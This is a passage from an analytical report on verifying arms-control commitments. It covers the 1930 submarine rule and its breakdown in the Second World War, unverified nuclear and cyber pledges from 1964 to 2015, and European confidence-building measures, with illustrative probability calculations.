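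Article 22, the rule on use, required submarines to obey the same law as surface warships, which could not sink a merchant ship until its passengers, crew and papers were in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The rule did not protect a merchant ship that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

Governments had first tried to adopt this rule in 1922, at the Washington naval conference. The treaty they drafted, reproduced by the ICRC, required a warship to order a merchant ship to submit to a search before seizing it, and to move the people aboard to safety before destroying it. It would have let governments punish anyone who broke the rule as if for piracy. The treaty never took effect because France refused to ratify it. The 1930 version dropped the reference to piracy.

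The tonnage limits expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. That year governments restated it word for word in a protocol, which a considerable number of other states joined, according to the legal database Lagen.nu. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) records that Germany and Britain both reaffirmed the rule.

### Checking and cheating on tonnage

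Each party had to send the others the tonnage, waterline length, greatest width, depth below the waterline and largest gun caliber of every new submarine, once within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completing the boat. Foreign naval attachés could count hulls and estimate their length, much as the spies and journalists in Coe and Vaynman's account watched larger warships under construction, but weight was harder to judge.

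A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, and a ton of seawater fills about 35 cubic feet. An observer can therefore estimate tonnage as

length × beam × draft × fullness / 35,

where fullness is the share of a rectangular box of those dimensions that the hull would fill. Suppose a submarine is 300 feet long and 27 feet wide, with a draft of 14 feet and a fullness of 0.5. It displaces 1,620 tons. If the true draft is 16 feet, it displaces about 1,850. The extra two feet are under water, and even an observer who measured them would not have proof of cheating. The treaty counted a submarine's weight without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water, so a boat might float lower simply because its tanks were full.

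Several navies took advantage of this uncertainty, most famously with surface ships. Italy built heavy cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit set in 1922. The naval treaty of 1936 capped battleships at 35,000 tons, and Germany accepted the same cap in an agreement with Britain the next year. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it at about 41,000.

Germany also evaded the Treaty of Versailles, which banned it from having any submarines. In the 1920s German engineers designed submarines for foreign customers through a firm in the Netherlands, and the navy later stockpiled parts in secret. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build submarines again, and Germany commissioned the first one 11 days later. Without the stockpile, reversing the ban should have taken a year or more.

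Japan left the system openly. A list of court exhibits published by Cultural Japan includes Japan's notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty in December 1934 and from the London conference in January 1936. In February 1938 Japan refused a request from Britain, the United States and France to reveal its building plans.

The capability limits were therefore far from secure, but cheating on them left physical evidence. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British officers found that it was over the limit. The ship had been overweight since its completion years earlier, so the evidence was still there when it reached Gibraltar.

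### Anonymous attacks in the Mediterranean

The use rule was first seriously tested in 1937, during the Spanish Civil War. Unidentified submarines attacked merchant ships of any nationality in the Mediterranean without warning. Both sides in Spain denied responsibility. The crews of the damaged ships knew that somebody had broken the rule, but they could not tell which navy owned a submerged submarine. Most of the attacking submarines were Italian, sent secretly to help General Franco cut off supplies to the Spanish Republic.

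Nine countries, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, signed an agreement at Nyon in Switzerland on 14 September. Its preamble, summarized by Lagen.nu (1937), described the attacks as violations of the rules of 1930 and 1936. Britain and France were to provide at least 60 destroyers to patrol the main trade routes, according to *Nyon Agreement*, a press report in Papers Past. *Against Piracy*, another report there, explained that the patrols could counter-attack and, if possible, destroy any submarine making such attacks. Three days later the nine powers extended the agreement to attacks by surface ships and aircraft.

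The signatories invited Italy to join the patrols. According to Papers Past's *Piracy Patrol*, Italy refused because the plan gave it only the Tyrrhenian Sea, off its own western coast, and Italy demanded equality with any other power throughout the Mediterranean.

The attacks stopped almost immediately. The patrols could enforce the rule without proof of which country was breaking it, because a destroyer captain needed to know only that a submarine was attacking a merchant ship. The patrols may have been the reason the attacks stopped, but Italy may also have feared exposure. The patrolling navies were at peace and had ships to spare, and Italy gave up little by stopping.

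### From the *Athenia* to unrestricted warfare

German submarines entered the Second World War under orders to obey the submarine rule. Unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning, had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and Adolf Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, reminded his captains of the order by radio on 3 September 1939.

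That evening the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Its captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro reports that the evening was clear, that the liner was lit and not zigzagging, and that Lemp had come close enough to see its outline.

Hitler and the head of the navy, Erich Raeder, were convinced that no German submarine could have sunk the ship. They learned that U-30 had done so only when it returned at the end of the month. According to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*, Raeder said that Hitler then ordered the navy to keep denying it, and Germany accused Winston Churchill of sinking the ship to turn Americans against Germany. An inspector who questioned Raeder in the first weeks might have heard a sincere but false denial.

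Germany then loosened the rule in steps, which the Nuremberg tribunal later traced in its judgment of Dönitz, reproduced by PHDN.

| Date | Ships that German submarines could attack without warning |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Any ship, including neutrals, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 17 October 1939 | All enemy merchant ships |
| 1 January 1940 | Greek ships in a zone around the British Isles, and ships of every nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
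| 6 January 1940 | All ships in a defined area of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | Ships near enemy coasts wherever Germany could pretend that mines had sunk them, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |

Meanwhile the British Admiralty armed merchant ships, sent many of them in convoys with armed escorts and told them to report any submarine's position by radio. On 1 October it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. Article 22 did not protect a ship that actively resisted a search, and Germany argued that these ships would resist. The article did not specify whether carrying a gun or sending a radio message counted as resistance. Legro adds that Britain took some of these measures because it believed the attack on the *Athenia* was deliberate, so Lemp's action contributed to the resistance that Germany later cited as justification.

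Britain abandoned the rule more slowly. On 8 May 1940 it announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States abandoned the rule on its first day at war, 7 December 1941, when the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. American officers had been planning this before the attack, according to the Naval Submarine League. Hyman Rickover, then a navy lieutenant, had argued publicly in 1935 that the rule was impractical and that navies would have to abandon it whatever the treaties required.

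### The judgment on Dönitz

The Nuremberg tribunal refused to convict Dönitz for attacking armed British merchant ships. But it found that he had violated the 1936 protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships in declared zones, because the protocol made no exception for such zones. He had also ordered captains not to rescue survivors. His defense argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous, but according to the judgment, reproduced by PHDN, a captain who could not rescue the people aboard a merchant ship had to let it pass. The tribunal found too little evidence that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors.

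Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had meanwhile sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific. In a statement quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, Kranzbühler said he wanted to establish that the American navy had interpreted the rule exactly as the German navy had. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The judges upheld the rule but were unwilling to punish Dönitz for a practice that the victors had shared. They cited Nimitz's answers and the British order for the Skagerrak, and did not base any of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law.

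### Whether verification would have saved the rule

The rules on submarine use had no verification provisions, but detecting violations was not the main problem. Ships sent distress calls, survivors described the attacks, and in November 1939 Germany itself warned neutral countries that their ships were no longer safe around Britain.

The cause of an individual sinking was sometimes less clear. In a Nuremberg transcript published by the Harvard Law School Library (1946), the defense explained that Germany had tried to keep Britain uncertain whether a torpedo or a mine had sunk a ship. The British navy sometimes sent minesweepers to a place where a submarine had attacked, and hunted for submarines where a ship had hit a mine. This deception helped submarines escape, but it could not hide a campaign that sank ships around the British Isles for months.

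Quick detection was not enough, because Germany could abandon the rule with a radio message, while Britain needed months or years to build more escort ships. Inspectors in German ports might have counted torpedoes and submarines, but they could not have stopped Germany from sending the message.

The small size of the German fleet did more to limit the damage. Germany began the war with only 26 ocean-going submarines. Eighteen were already in position around the British Isles, but normally only about a third of the fleet could be on patrol at a time. Dönitz thought he needed 300, which could have kept about 100 on patrol. Breaking the use limit immediately would have given the few submarines he had some easy targets, but the benefit of breaking it depended on a capability that took years to build.

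### Competing explanations

Obeying the rule put the submarine in danger. It had to surface to stop and search a merchant ship, and there even a lightly armed ship could sink it, as Lamberth and Scharre note. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a submarine has a 5 percent chance of being lost each time it surfaces to search a ship, and a 1 percent chance if it attacks from under water. After 20 encounters, its chance of survival is 36 percent (0.95²⁰) if it obeys the rule and 82 percent (0.99²⁰) if it does not. Britain's decision to arm its merchant ships would have widened the gap. A submarine also had no room for a liner's passengers, so in the open Atlantic it could often comply only by letting the ship go.

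CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) says restraint did not last because of this kind of practical difficulty. The explanation is strong because three navies with different traditions broke the same rule. But it does not fully account for the timing, since German and British submarines faced much the same danger in September 1939.

Fear of retaliation might have preserved the rule, but British submarines had few German merchant ships to attack, because Britain's surface fleet had cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas at the start of the war. Germany was more careful with countries whose hostility would have done it serious harm. In January 1940, it exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships from the order to sink vessels near enemy coasts.

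Legro's own explanation is organizational culture, meaning a military's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. German submariners trained to be aggressive and to attack trade. The German navy had not ingrained the rule in their training, and waited until the eve of war to instruct its captains on how to follow it. The Royal Navy considered the battleship decisive and saw submarines mainly as scouts that might occasionally attack a warship.

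He compares each navy's mistakes. The first British submarine attack of the war was also a mistake, but its victim was another British submarine, the *Oxley*. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rule required, but a German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it. *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law.

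Legro also compares how Germany and Britain responded to violations of other wartime limits. Each government knew what had happened but decided for itself what the incident meant. When Polish troops used mustard gas in 1939 and killed several German soldiers, the German military, which did not favor gas warfare, assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered the attack, and it did not retaliate with gas. When 12 German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain, whose air force believed in strategic bombing, sent about 100 bombers to Berlin.

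Legro finds that culture correctly predicted the outcome in all seven of his cases of submarine, air and chemical warfare, while the traditional theory that all militaries tend to escalate was right in three. These results are impressive, but Legro had to judge both what each military's culture was and what each theory predicted. A skeptic could also argue that German culture reflected Germany's need to cut off British trade. Legro answers that Britain expected for years to fight Japan, which also depended on sea trade, yet never seriously considered using submarines to blockade it.

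The American decision is harder for him to explain. By his account, the United States neglected submarines between the wars much as Britain did, yet it adopted unrestricted warfare immediately. Culture probably helps explain why Britain kept to the rule until spring 1940, but the military advantage of surprise attacks better explains why all three navies eventually gave it up.

### What peacetime compliance revealed

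A navy at peace has no reason to sink merchant ships. Apart from the secret campaign in the Mediterranean, the major navies therefore had almost no occasion to break Article 22 before the war. Suppose a British official in 1938 thought there was a 50 percent chance that Germany would break the rule in wartime. Germany would have obeyed it in peacetime whether or not it planned to break it later, so its record should have left the estimate at

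(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

A record of never launching missiles automatically would be just as uninformative if no warning had ever given the system a reason to launch.

The official could have learned more from how submarine crews trained. Germany's emphasis on attacking trade was a reasonable sign of what would follow, but American training was misleading. In *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's book on the American decision, Wisecup (2010) notes that Article 22 had shaped American captains' thinking before the war. Many believed they would be personally liable if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, but after Pearl Harbor they were ordered to do so.

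## Unverified pledges on targeting, first use and deployment

The 1930 submarine rule provided for no inspections, but a violation left a sunken ship and usually some survivors. Governments have since made pledges about nuclear weapons and computer intrusions that also provide for no inspections, and violations of most of them would leave less evidence. Six such pledges, made between 1964 and 2015, differ widely in what outsiders could see and how quickly a government could go back on them.

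### Aiming missiles at the ocean

In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order their militaries to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) set a deadline of 30 May, after which the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

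The change was to settings in the missiles' computers. A missile can store several targets, and American crews had routinely left their missiles set to a target from the war plan. According to a White House (1994) statement, Trident and Peacekeeper missiles would now contain no targeting information. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference point, so crews would aim it at the ocean. For the Russian side, the White House relied on Russia's word that its measures were comparable.

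The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* noted that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the new targeting settings. It also reported that Russian commanders were untroubled because the change had not reduced their forces' readiness.

Bruce Blair, whose writing had brought Perimeter to Western attention, explained why the commanders could be so relaxed. He told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) that Russia had set its missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network. That is about 1 percent of the 15 minutes that, by his account, Russia allowed for detecting an attack and launching in response. American missiles could be re-aimed just as fast.

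No rival could detect the change and respond within ten seconds, so the pledge would have failed Nitze's standard even with an observer beside every missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), supporters of the pledge instead valued it as a symbol of better relations and argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target.

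Blair disputed this for Russian missiles, which he said would automatically revert to their main wartime targets at launch. An American missile launched by accident would land in the ocean. If he was right, the agreement gave Russians some protection against an accidental American launch but gave Americans none against a Russian one. His account came from his own research, and Russia never let anyone inspect a missile's computer to check it.

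### The Soviet promise not to strike first

In June 1982 the Soviet Union promised at the United Nations that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. NATO declined to make the same promise because it relied on the threat of nuclear use to deter an attack by the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces.

Western governments could watch Soviet exercises and read Soviet military journals, but a force getting ready to retaliate looks much like one getting ready to strike first. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Tactical Forces* (1985) judged from Soviet writings that the Pact would finish preparing its nuclear forces before any conventional fighting began, because Soviet leaders expected such a war to turn nuclear. Such preparation was compatible with the no-first-use pledge and also with an intention to break it, which Soviet leaders could have done with a single order.

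Better evidence came from the archives of former Soviet allies. The Warsaw Pact files that Poland opened in 2006 included a Soviet scenario for nuclear war in Europe, but the Washington Times (2006) dated it to 1979, three years before the pledge, so it cannot show that the Soviet Union broke its word. More direct evidence comes from a later article based on archival documents, the Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, which reports that the Pact kept a strategy of pre-emptive nuclear war until 1986, the year the Polish leader Wojciech Jaruzelski bluntly criticized it to his Soviet counterpart.

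A pre-emptive strike is one made because the enemy seems about to attack. American intelligence analysts thought that Soviet leaders would use nuclear weapons first only to forestall a large NATO nuclear strike or to avoid general defeat, and that Pact theorists had seriously considered only the first case. Soviet officers may have seen such a strike as an answer to a decision NATO had already made. It would still have been first use, and if they had misread NATO's preparations, it would have started a nuclear war that NATO had not intended. The plans were therefore hard to reconcile with the pledge, though they do not show what Soviet leaders would have ordered in a crisis.

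Even a complete set of plans might not have settled the matter. East German spies obtained NATO's real war plans, which were essentially defensive. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, East German and Soviet leaders took the plans as cover for a coming first strike.

Russia publicly dropped its no-first-use pledge. Blair traces the change to a draft military doctrine of May 1992, confirmed in November 1993. Russia's conventional army had by then disintegrated, and its planners expected to need nuclear weapons to make up for that weakness.

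### China's promise and its stored warheads

China promised on the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise since.

Many analysts found China's no-first-use pledge more believable than the Soviet one because of China's nuclear forces. For decades China had few missiles able to reach the United States, kept most warheads in storage away from the missiles, and had no good system for detecting an incoming attack. If China had struck first with such a force, the United States or the Soviet Union could still have destroyed it in return. China would also have needed hours or days to bring the warheads to the missiles, and satellites might have detected the movement. But poverty, or fear of losing control of the warheads, could have produced the same small and dispersed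 force without any commitment to restraint.

These signs are now weaker. In 2021 independent researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found three fields in China containing about 300 new missile silos. SIPRI judged in 2024 that China might for the first time be keeping a small number of warheads, perhaps 24, on missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon has estimated China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. It also believes China is preparing to launch its own missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the incoming missiles land.

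None of this breaks China's no-first-use pledge. China may want a larger force and faster launches because it fears that an American first strike, backed by missile defenses, could leave it unable to retaliate. But a country that launches on warning will become the first user if the warning is false. There is also an old disagreement over whether China would consider itself bound by the pledge after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. China's archives on these questions are closed, so outsiders know far less about its war plans than about the Warsaw Pact's.

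### The presidential initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest of these pledges concerned tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms intended for battlefields and ships. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ballistic missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He said the United States would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, and invited the Soviets to do the same.

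Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, and to move naval weapons into central storage. In January 1992 Yeltsin accepted these commitments for Russia and also promised to eliminate a third of the sea-based tactical weapons and half of those carried by aircraft and air defense missiles.

There was no treaty text to define words such as "eliminate" or "withdraw" precisely, and there were no inspections. Other countries could see some of the results, such as the departure of American weapons from allied territory, but they could not count warheads in Russian depots. NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, calls the pledges non-verifiable but estimates that they led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons.

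Both governments had reasons to act even if they did not trust each other. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, stress Soviet fears of losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the country weakened. A government with that fear would have wanted the warheads in secure storage even if the United States had cheated.

How quickly either side could reverse its pledges depended on whether it had destroyed its weapons or stored them. Rebuilding a destroyed warhead takes years, but a stored one can go back aboard a ship in days or weeks. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* points out that Bush's promise about ships applied in "normal circumstances", which implicitly left the United States free to redeploy the weapons in a crisis. The United States kept warheads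 for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage until it decided to retire them in a 2010 policy review.

The main dispute is about Russia's ground forces. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say Russia would carry out all its pledges, and in 2020 the United States formally concluded that Russia had not done so. Russia had gathered its tactical weapons into fewer storage sites and had probably made the cuts it claimed, but it still had nuclear warheads for its army's short-range missiles, which it had promised to eliminate. Russian officials had said so, and in 2019 the defense ministry's website described the army's new Iskander missile as able to carry a nuclear warhead. In 2018 Russia had responded to earlier criticism by saying that it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 percent and put the rest in central storage on its own territory. In 2023 President Vladimir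 Putin announced that Russia had moved some of these weapons to Belarus.

American findings have been inconsistent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a later government report as finding that Russia had met its obligations under the initiatives, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 judgment. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) moved the subject to an appended report for the Senate. Earlier editions covered the initiatives between New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the 2025 edition has nothing between those two sections. Without agreed definitions or inspections, a reader cannot easily tell whether Russia's conduct changed or only the American description of it.

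### A ceiling of 880 cruise missiles

Sea-launched cruise missiles were one of the last obstacles to START. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to limit nuclear ones. The United States refused, arguing that they were not strategic weapons and that limits on them were, in the words of its official analysis, "inherently unverifiable". Nuclear and conventional Tomahawks looked much the same from outside, and the US Navy had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

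The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes the compromise, a pair of identical declarations outside the treaty. Each year, each side would declare the maximum number of nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. Neither could deploy more than 880. They would also exchange confidential figures for missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometers, which only the Soviet Union had.

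The limit of 880 missiles restrained very little. It applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so a navy with 2,000 missiles could comply by leaving 1,120 ashore. A government could also change its planned numbers every year, as long as it stayed within the limit. The United States neither had nor planned to have as many as 880. A party that never wanted more than 880 would comply whether or not it took the declaration seriously, so a rival could learn almost nothing from its compliance.

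About two months after the two governments signed START, Bush and Gorbachev promised to take these weapons off their ships, and American officials expected both sides to declare zero once they had done so. This sweeping promise, which contained no numbers or definitions, therefore did more than the modest numerical declarations that preceded it.

"Inherently unverifiable" was also too strong. In July 1989 American scientists, invited by the Soviet Union, had used a radiation detector to pick up a nuclear warhead in a launch tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. A navy could have defeated the method with shielding or by loading its warheads after the visit, but the experiment showed that inspectors could learn something about a missile without opening it. The obstacle was partly that the US Navy did not want such inspectors on its own ships.

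### The cyber pledge of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

This pledge was easier to check than the nuclear ones because the victims had the evidence. A company can find an intruder's software on its own machines, and security firms that protect many companies can count the intrusions. The American firm FireEye did this in a June 2016 study of 262 break-ins since 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working for the Chinese state. Active break-ins fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016.

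It is unclear how much the pledge contributed to the decline, which FireEye found began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces. Fear of American sanctions in 2015 may also have contributed. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into its customers' networks from the day after the agreement. Most of these customers were technology and pharmaceutical companies.

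A fall in detected break-ins can also mean that intruders have become harder to catch. Suppose there are 60 intrusions a month and victims detect half of them, or 30. If intrusions drop to 40 and victims detect only a fifth, or eight, the recorded total falls by 73 percent while the true number falls by a third. Many analysts thought that Chinese hacking was shifting from easily detected military units to more careful groups working for the Ministry of State Security.

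American officials were no longer satisfied by November 2018, when a senior National Security Agency official said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The pledge, much like the Biological Weapons Convention, prohibited activities according to their purpose, so an investigator who proved that a Chinese agency had copied an aircraft design would still have to show that it meant to help a manufacturer rather than the air force. An agency that had paused its commercial spying could also resume it as soon as its hackers received new orders.

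### How the pledges compare

The table sets out the results. The times for moving stored warheads are rough estimates.

| Pledge | What outsiders could see | Time needed to undo it | What they later learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting, 1994 | Almost nothing | Ten seconds, according to Blair | Russian missiles kept their wartime targets in memory |
| Soviet no-first-use, 1982 | Forces and exercises that fitted either policy | One order | Plans for pre-emptive strikes reportedly lasted until 1986 |
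| Chinese no-first-use, since 1964 | Missile bases, new silos and some signs of how China stores warheads | Hours or days for stored warheads, one order for those on missiles | No known breach, but weaker physical signs of restraint |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | Many withdrawals, but not the contents of Russian depots | Days or weeks for stored warheads, years for destroyed ones | Perhaps 17,000 weapons withdrawn, though Russia kept some it had promised to eliminate |
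| Cruise-missile declarations, 1991 | Ships, but not which missiles were nuclear | Days to load missiles from storage | The presidential initiatives made the ceiling irrelevant |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Many intrusions, but not always their purpose | One order | Detected intrusions fell from 2014, and by 2018 the United States was alleging breaches |

The presidential initiatives changed the most because they required each military to move or destroy physical objects, and because both governments wanted that done anyway. None of the pledges was verified, so verification does not explain why some mattered more than others.

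### What a pledge can do without verification

A leader who makes a pledge usually has to give orders to carry it out. Bush's speech led the navy to unload its ships. Clinton's agreement with Yeltsin led missile crews to change their settings, though they could change them back. To cheat after that, a government must issue new orders, and anyone who receives them could reveal them. A pledge that lasts for decades can also shape what a military buys and how it trains, as China's may have done.

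The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes promises like the cruise-missile declarations as "politically binding". A state can abandon one without legal penalty, but the other side has every reason to care whether it complies and may respond politically if it does not. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* leaves open what that response would be, so the main cost of cheating is to a state's reputation. If exposure would cost a government L, the chance of exposure is d and cheating brings a gain of G, the threat of exposure deters cheating only if

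d × L > G.

Suppose a government would gain 3 units from breaking a pledge and lose 20 if exposed. It is deterred if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 15 percent. A government planning to hack hundreds of foreign companies should expect a much higher chance. One that quietly restored its missiles' targets could expect almost no chance of exposure, so it would have little reputational reason to keep its pledge. It would have equally little reason to keep a pledge of human control that a technician can cancel in software.

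Pledges also give later critics a standard to cite. The United States could accuse Russia of keeping warheads that Yeltsin had promised to eliminate, and Russia felt it had to answer, although it had broken no treaty. Two months after Obama and Xi made the cyber pledge, the G20 leaders accepted the same rule against commercial theft, and when the United States brought its charges in 2018, several allies joined in the criticism. None of this forced Russia or China to comply, but neither could as easily claim that it had never accepted the rule.

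### False reassurance

In his 1996 State of the Union address, Clinton told Americans that "there is not a single Russian missile pointed at America's children". This may have been true of the missiles' settings at that moment, but he could not verify it, and Russia could have changed the settings ten seconds later. Blair told Congress that the two presidents had created a widespread impression that the missiles no longer posed an immediate threat, though their steps were "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". Waller (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, also questioned the administration's claims, more on public policy than on engineering grounds.

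Believing that missiles are no longer targeted can do harm if it leads people to neglect the remaining danger. Blair thought the greatest risk was that Russia would launch missiles by mistake as its command system weakened. He noted that in January 1995, eight months after detargeting took effect, a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a false alarm that reached Yeltsin. About 2,000 Russian warheads were then ready to launch on warning. People who thought the missiles were aimed at nothing had less reason to demand that either government take them off alert.

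The damage from a false pledge depends on whether anyone relies on it. NATO kept its forces in place after the Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982, so it would have lost little if the pledge was false. If NATO had withdrawn its own nuclear weapons in return, a false pledge could have been disastrous.

### Violations that nobody found

A list of broken pledges contains only the breaches that somebody discovered. Suppose governments make 100 unverified pledges and break 40 of them. If outsiders discover a quarter of the breaches, the record will show ten broken pledges and 90 that seem to have held. If they discover nine-tenths, it will show 36 broken pledges and 64 that seem to have held. Governments broke the same number of pledges in both cases, but the pledges that were easier to check look worse.

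This is a reason not to conclude from the table that China kept its nuclear promise better than its cyber promise. Companies were looking for intrusions every day, whereas nobody outside China can read its nuclear war plans. Historians know as much as they do about the Warsaw Pact because its members' governments fell and some of their successors opened the files, though Russia has kept most of its own closed.

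The record can also overstate how often governments break such pledges, because the press reports breaches but not a missile crew following its orders for 20 years. A government may also publicize a rival's suspected violation for political reasons, as American officials did with Soviet test yields.

How much a clean record should reassure a government therefore depends on the chance that it would have discovered a breach. Take a government that begins with a 50 percent suspicion that its rival is cheating and then finds no evidence. If it had a 90 percent chance of discovering a breach, its suspicion should fall to

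(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09,

or 9 percent. With a 25 percent chance of discovery it should fall only to 43 percent. For the targets stored in a Russian missile, where the chance of discovery was close to zero, years without any evidence of cheating should have left the suspicion almost where it began.

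## Doctrine exchanges and confidence-building between militaries

A government that cannot inspect a rival's launch computer can still ask the rival's officers how they would use it. Their answers may be false, but they contain more detail than a pledge, and if they are true, some of the details should match how the rival's forces train, spend and deploy. European and American militaries began exchanging such information in earnest in the 1980s. These exchanges are confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce misjudgment through shared information or contact, without limiting forces.

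### How an account of doctrine becomes evidence

A military's doctrine is the set of principles by which it plans and trains to fight. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact declared that its doctrine was purely defensive. It could declare this without changing its forces, but Western analysts could work out what ought to change if the declaration was true. An army that expects only to defend its territory has less need for tank divisions close to the border or equipment for crossing rivers in enemy country, and its exercises should concentrate on holding ground.

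In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. Western governments could watch the tanks leave. In Robert Jervis's terms, the announcement was a signal and the withdrawal was closer to an index. The withdrawal made a surprise attack on NATO harder to carry out, though it did not prove that Soviet leaders had peaceful intentions.

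A state that gives a false account must either arrange its forces to fit the story, which costs money and may weaken its real plan, or leave them alone and hope that nobody notices the mismatch. Budgets, manuals, exercises and promotions usually come from different offices, so many people would have to keep the story consistent for years. Suppose a rival makes five comparisons, each with a 20 percent chance of exposing a false account. If the chances are independent, at least one comparison will expose it with probability

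1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

The true figure would probably be lower, because one careful deception could cover several comparisons at once.

Comparing officers' account of their doctrine with their forces is useful only if the forces would look different were the account false. Soviet exercises did not meet this condition, because they were consistent with the no-first-use pledge whether or not it was sincere. An account can also be true when officers give it but out of date a year later.

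### Stockholm and the Vienna Document

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked European and North American states to announce their largest exercises but provided for no inspections. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without giving all the promised details, and other states had no right to inspect it. Thirty-five states agreed on stronger rules in Stockholm in 1986, after Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the conference in person that his government would accept on-site inspections. The Vienna Document of 1990 required states to share more information, and later versions lowered the thresholds for announcing exercises.

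| Agreement | Advance notice | Troops that require notice | Troops that require foreign observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 | Invitations voluntary | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 | 17,000 | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |
| Vienna Document, since 1992 | 42 days | 9,000 | 13,000 | Up to three a year in each state, plus visits to check declared units |

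Under the Stockholm rules, inspectors could enter a country within 36 hours of asking and stay for 48. American officers made the first such inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. States also exchanged calendars of the exercises planned for the coming year, so a large gathering of troops missing from the calendar would stand out.

The Vienna Document requires states to exchange information each year on their units, major weapons, planned deployments and military budgets. A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other must answer within 48 hours. These rules cover conventional forces in Europe and give inspectors no access to nuclear command, but they make some claims about doctrine easier to check.

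### Talks among generals and nuclear powers

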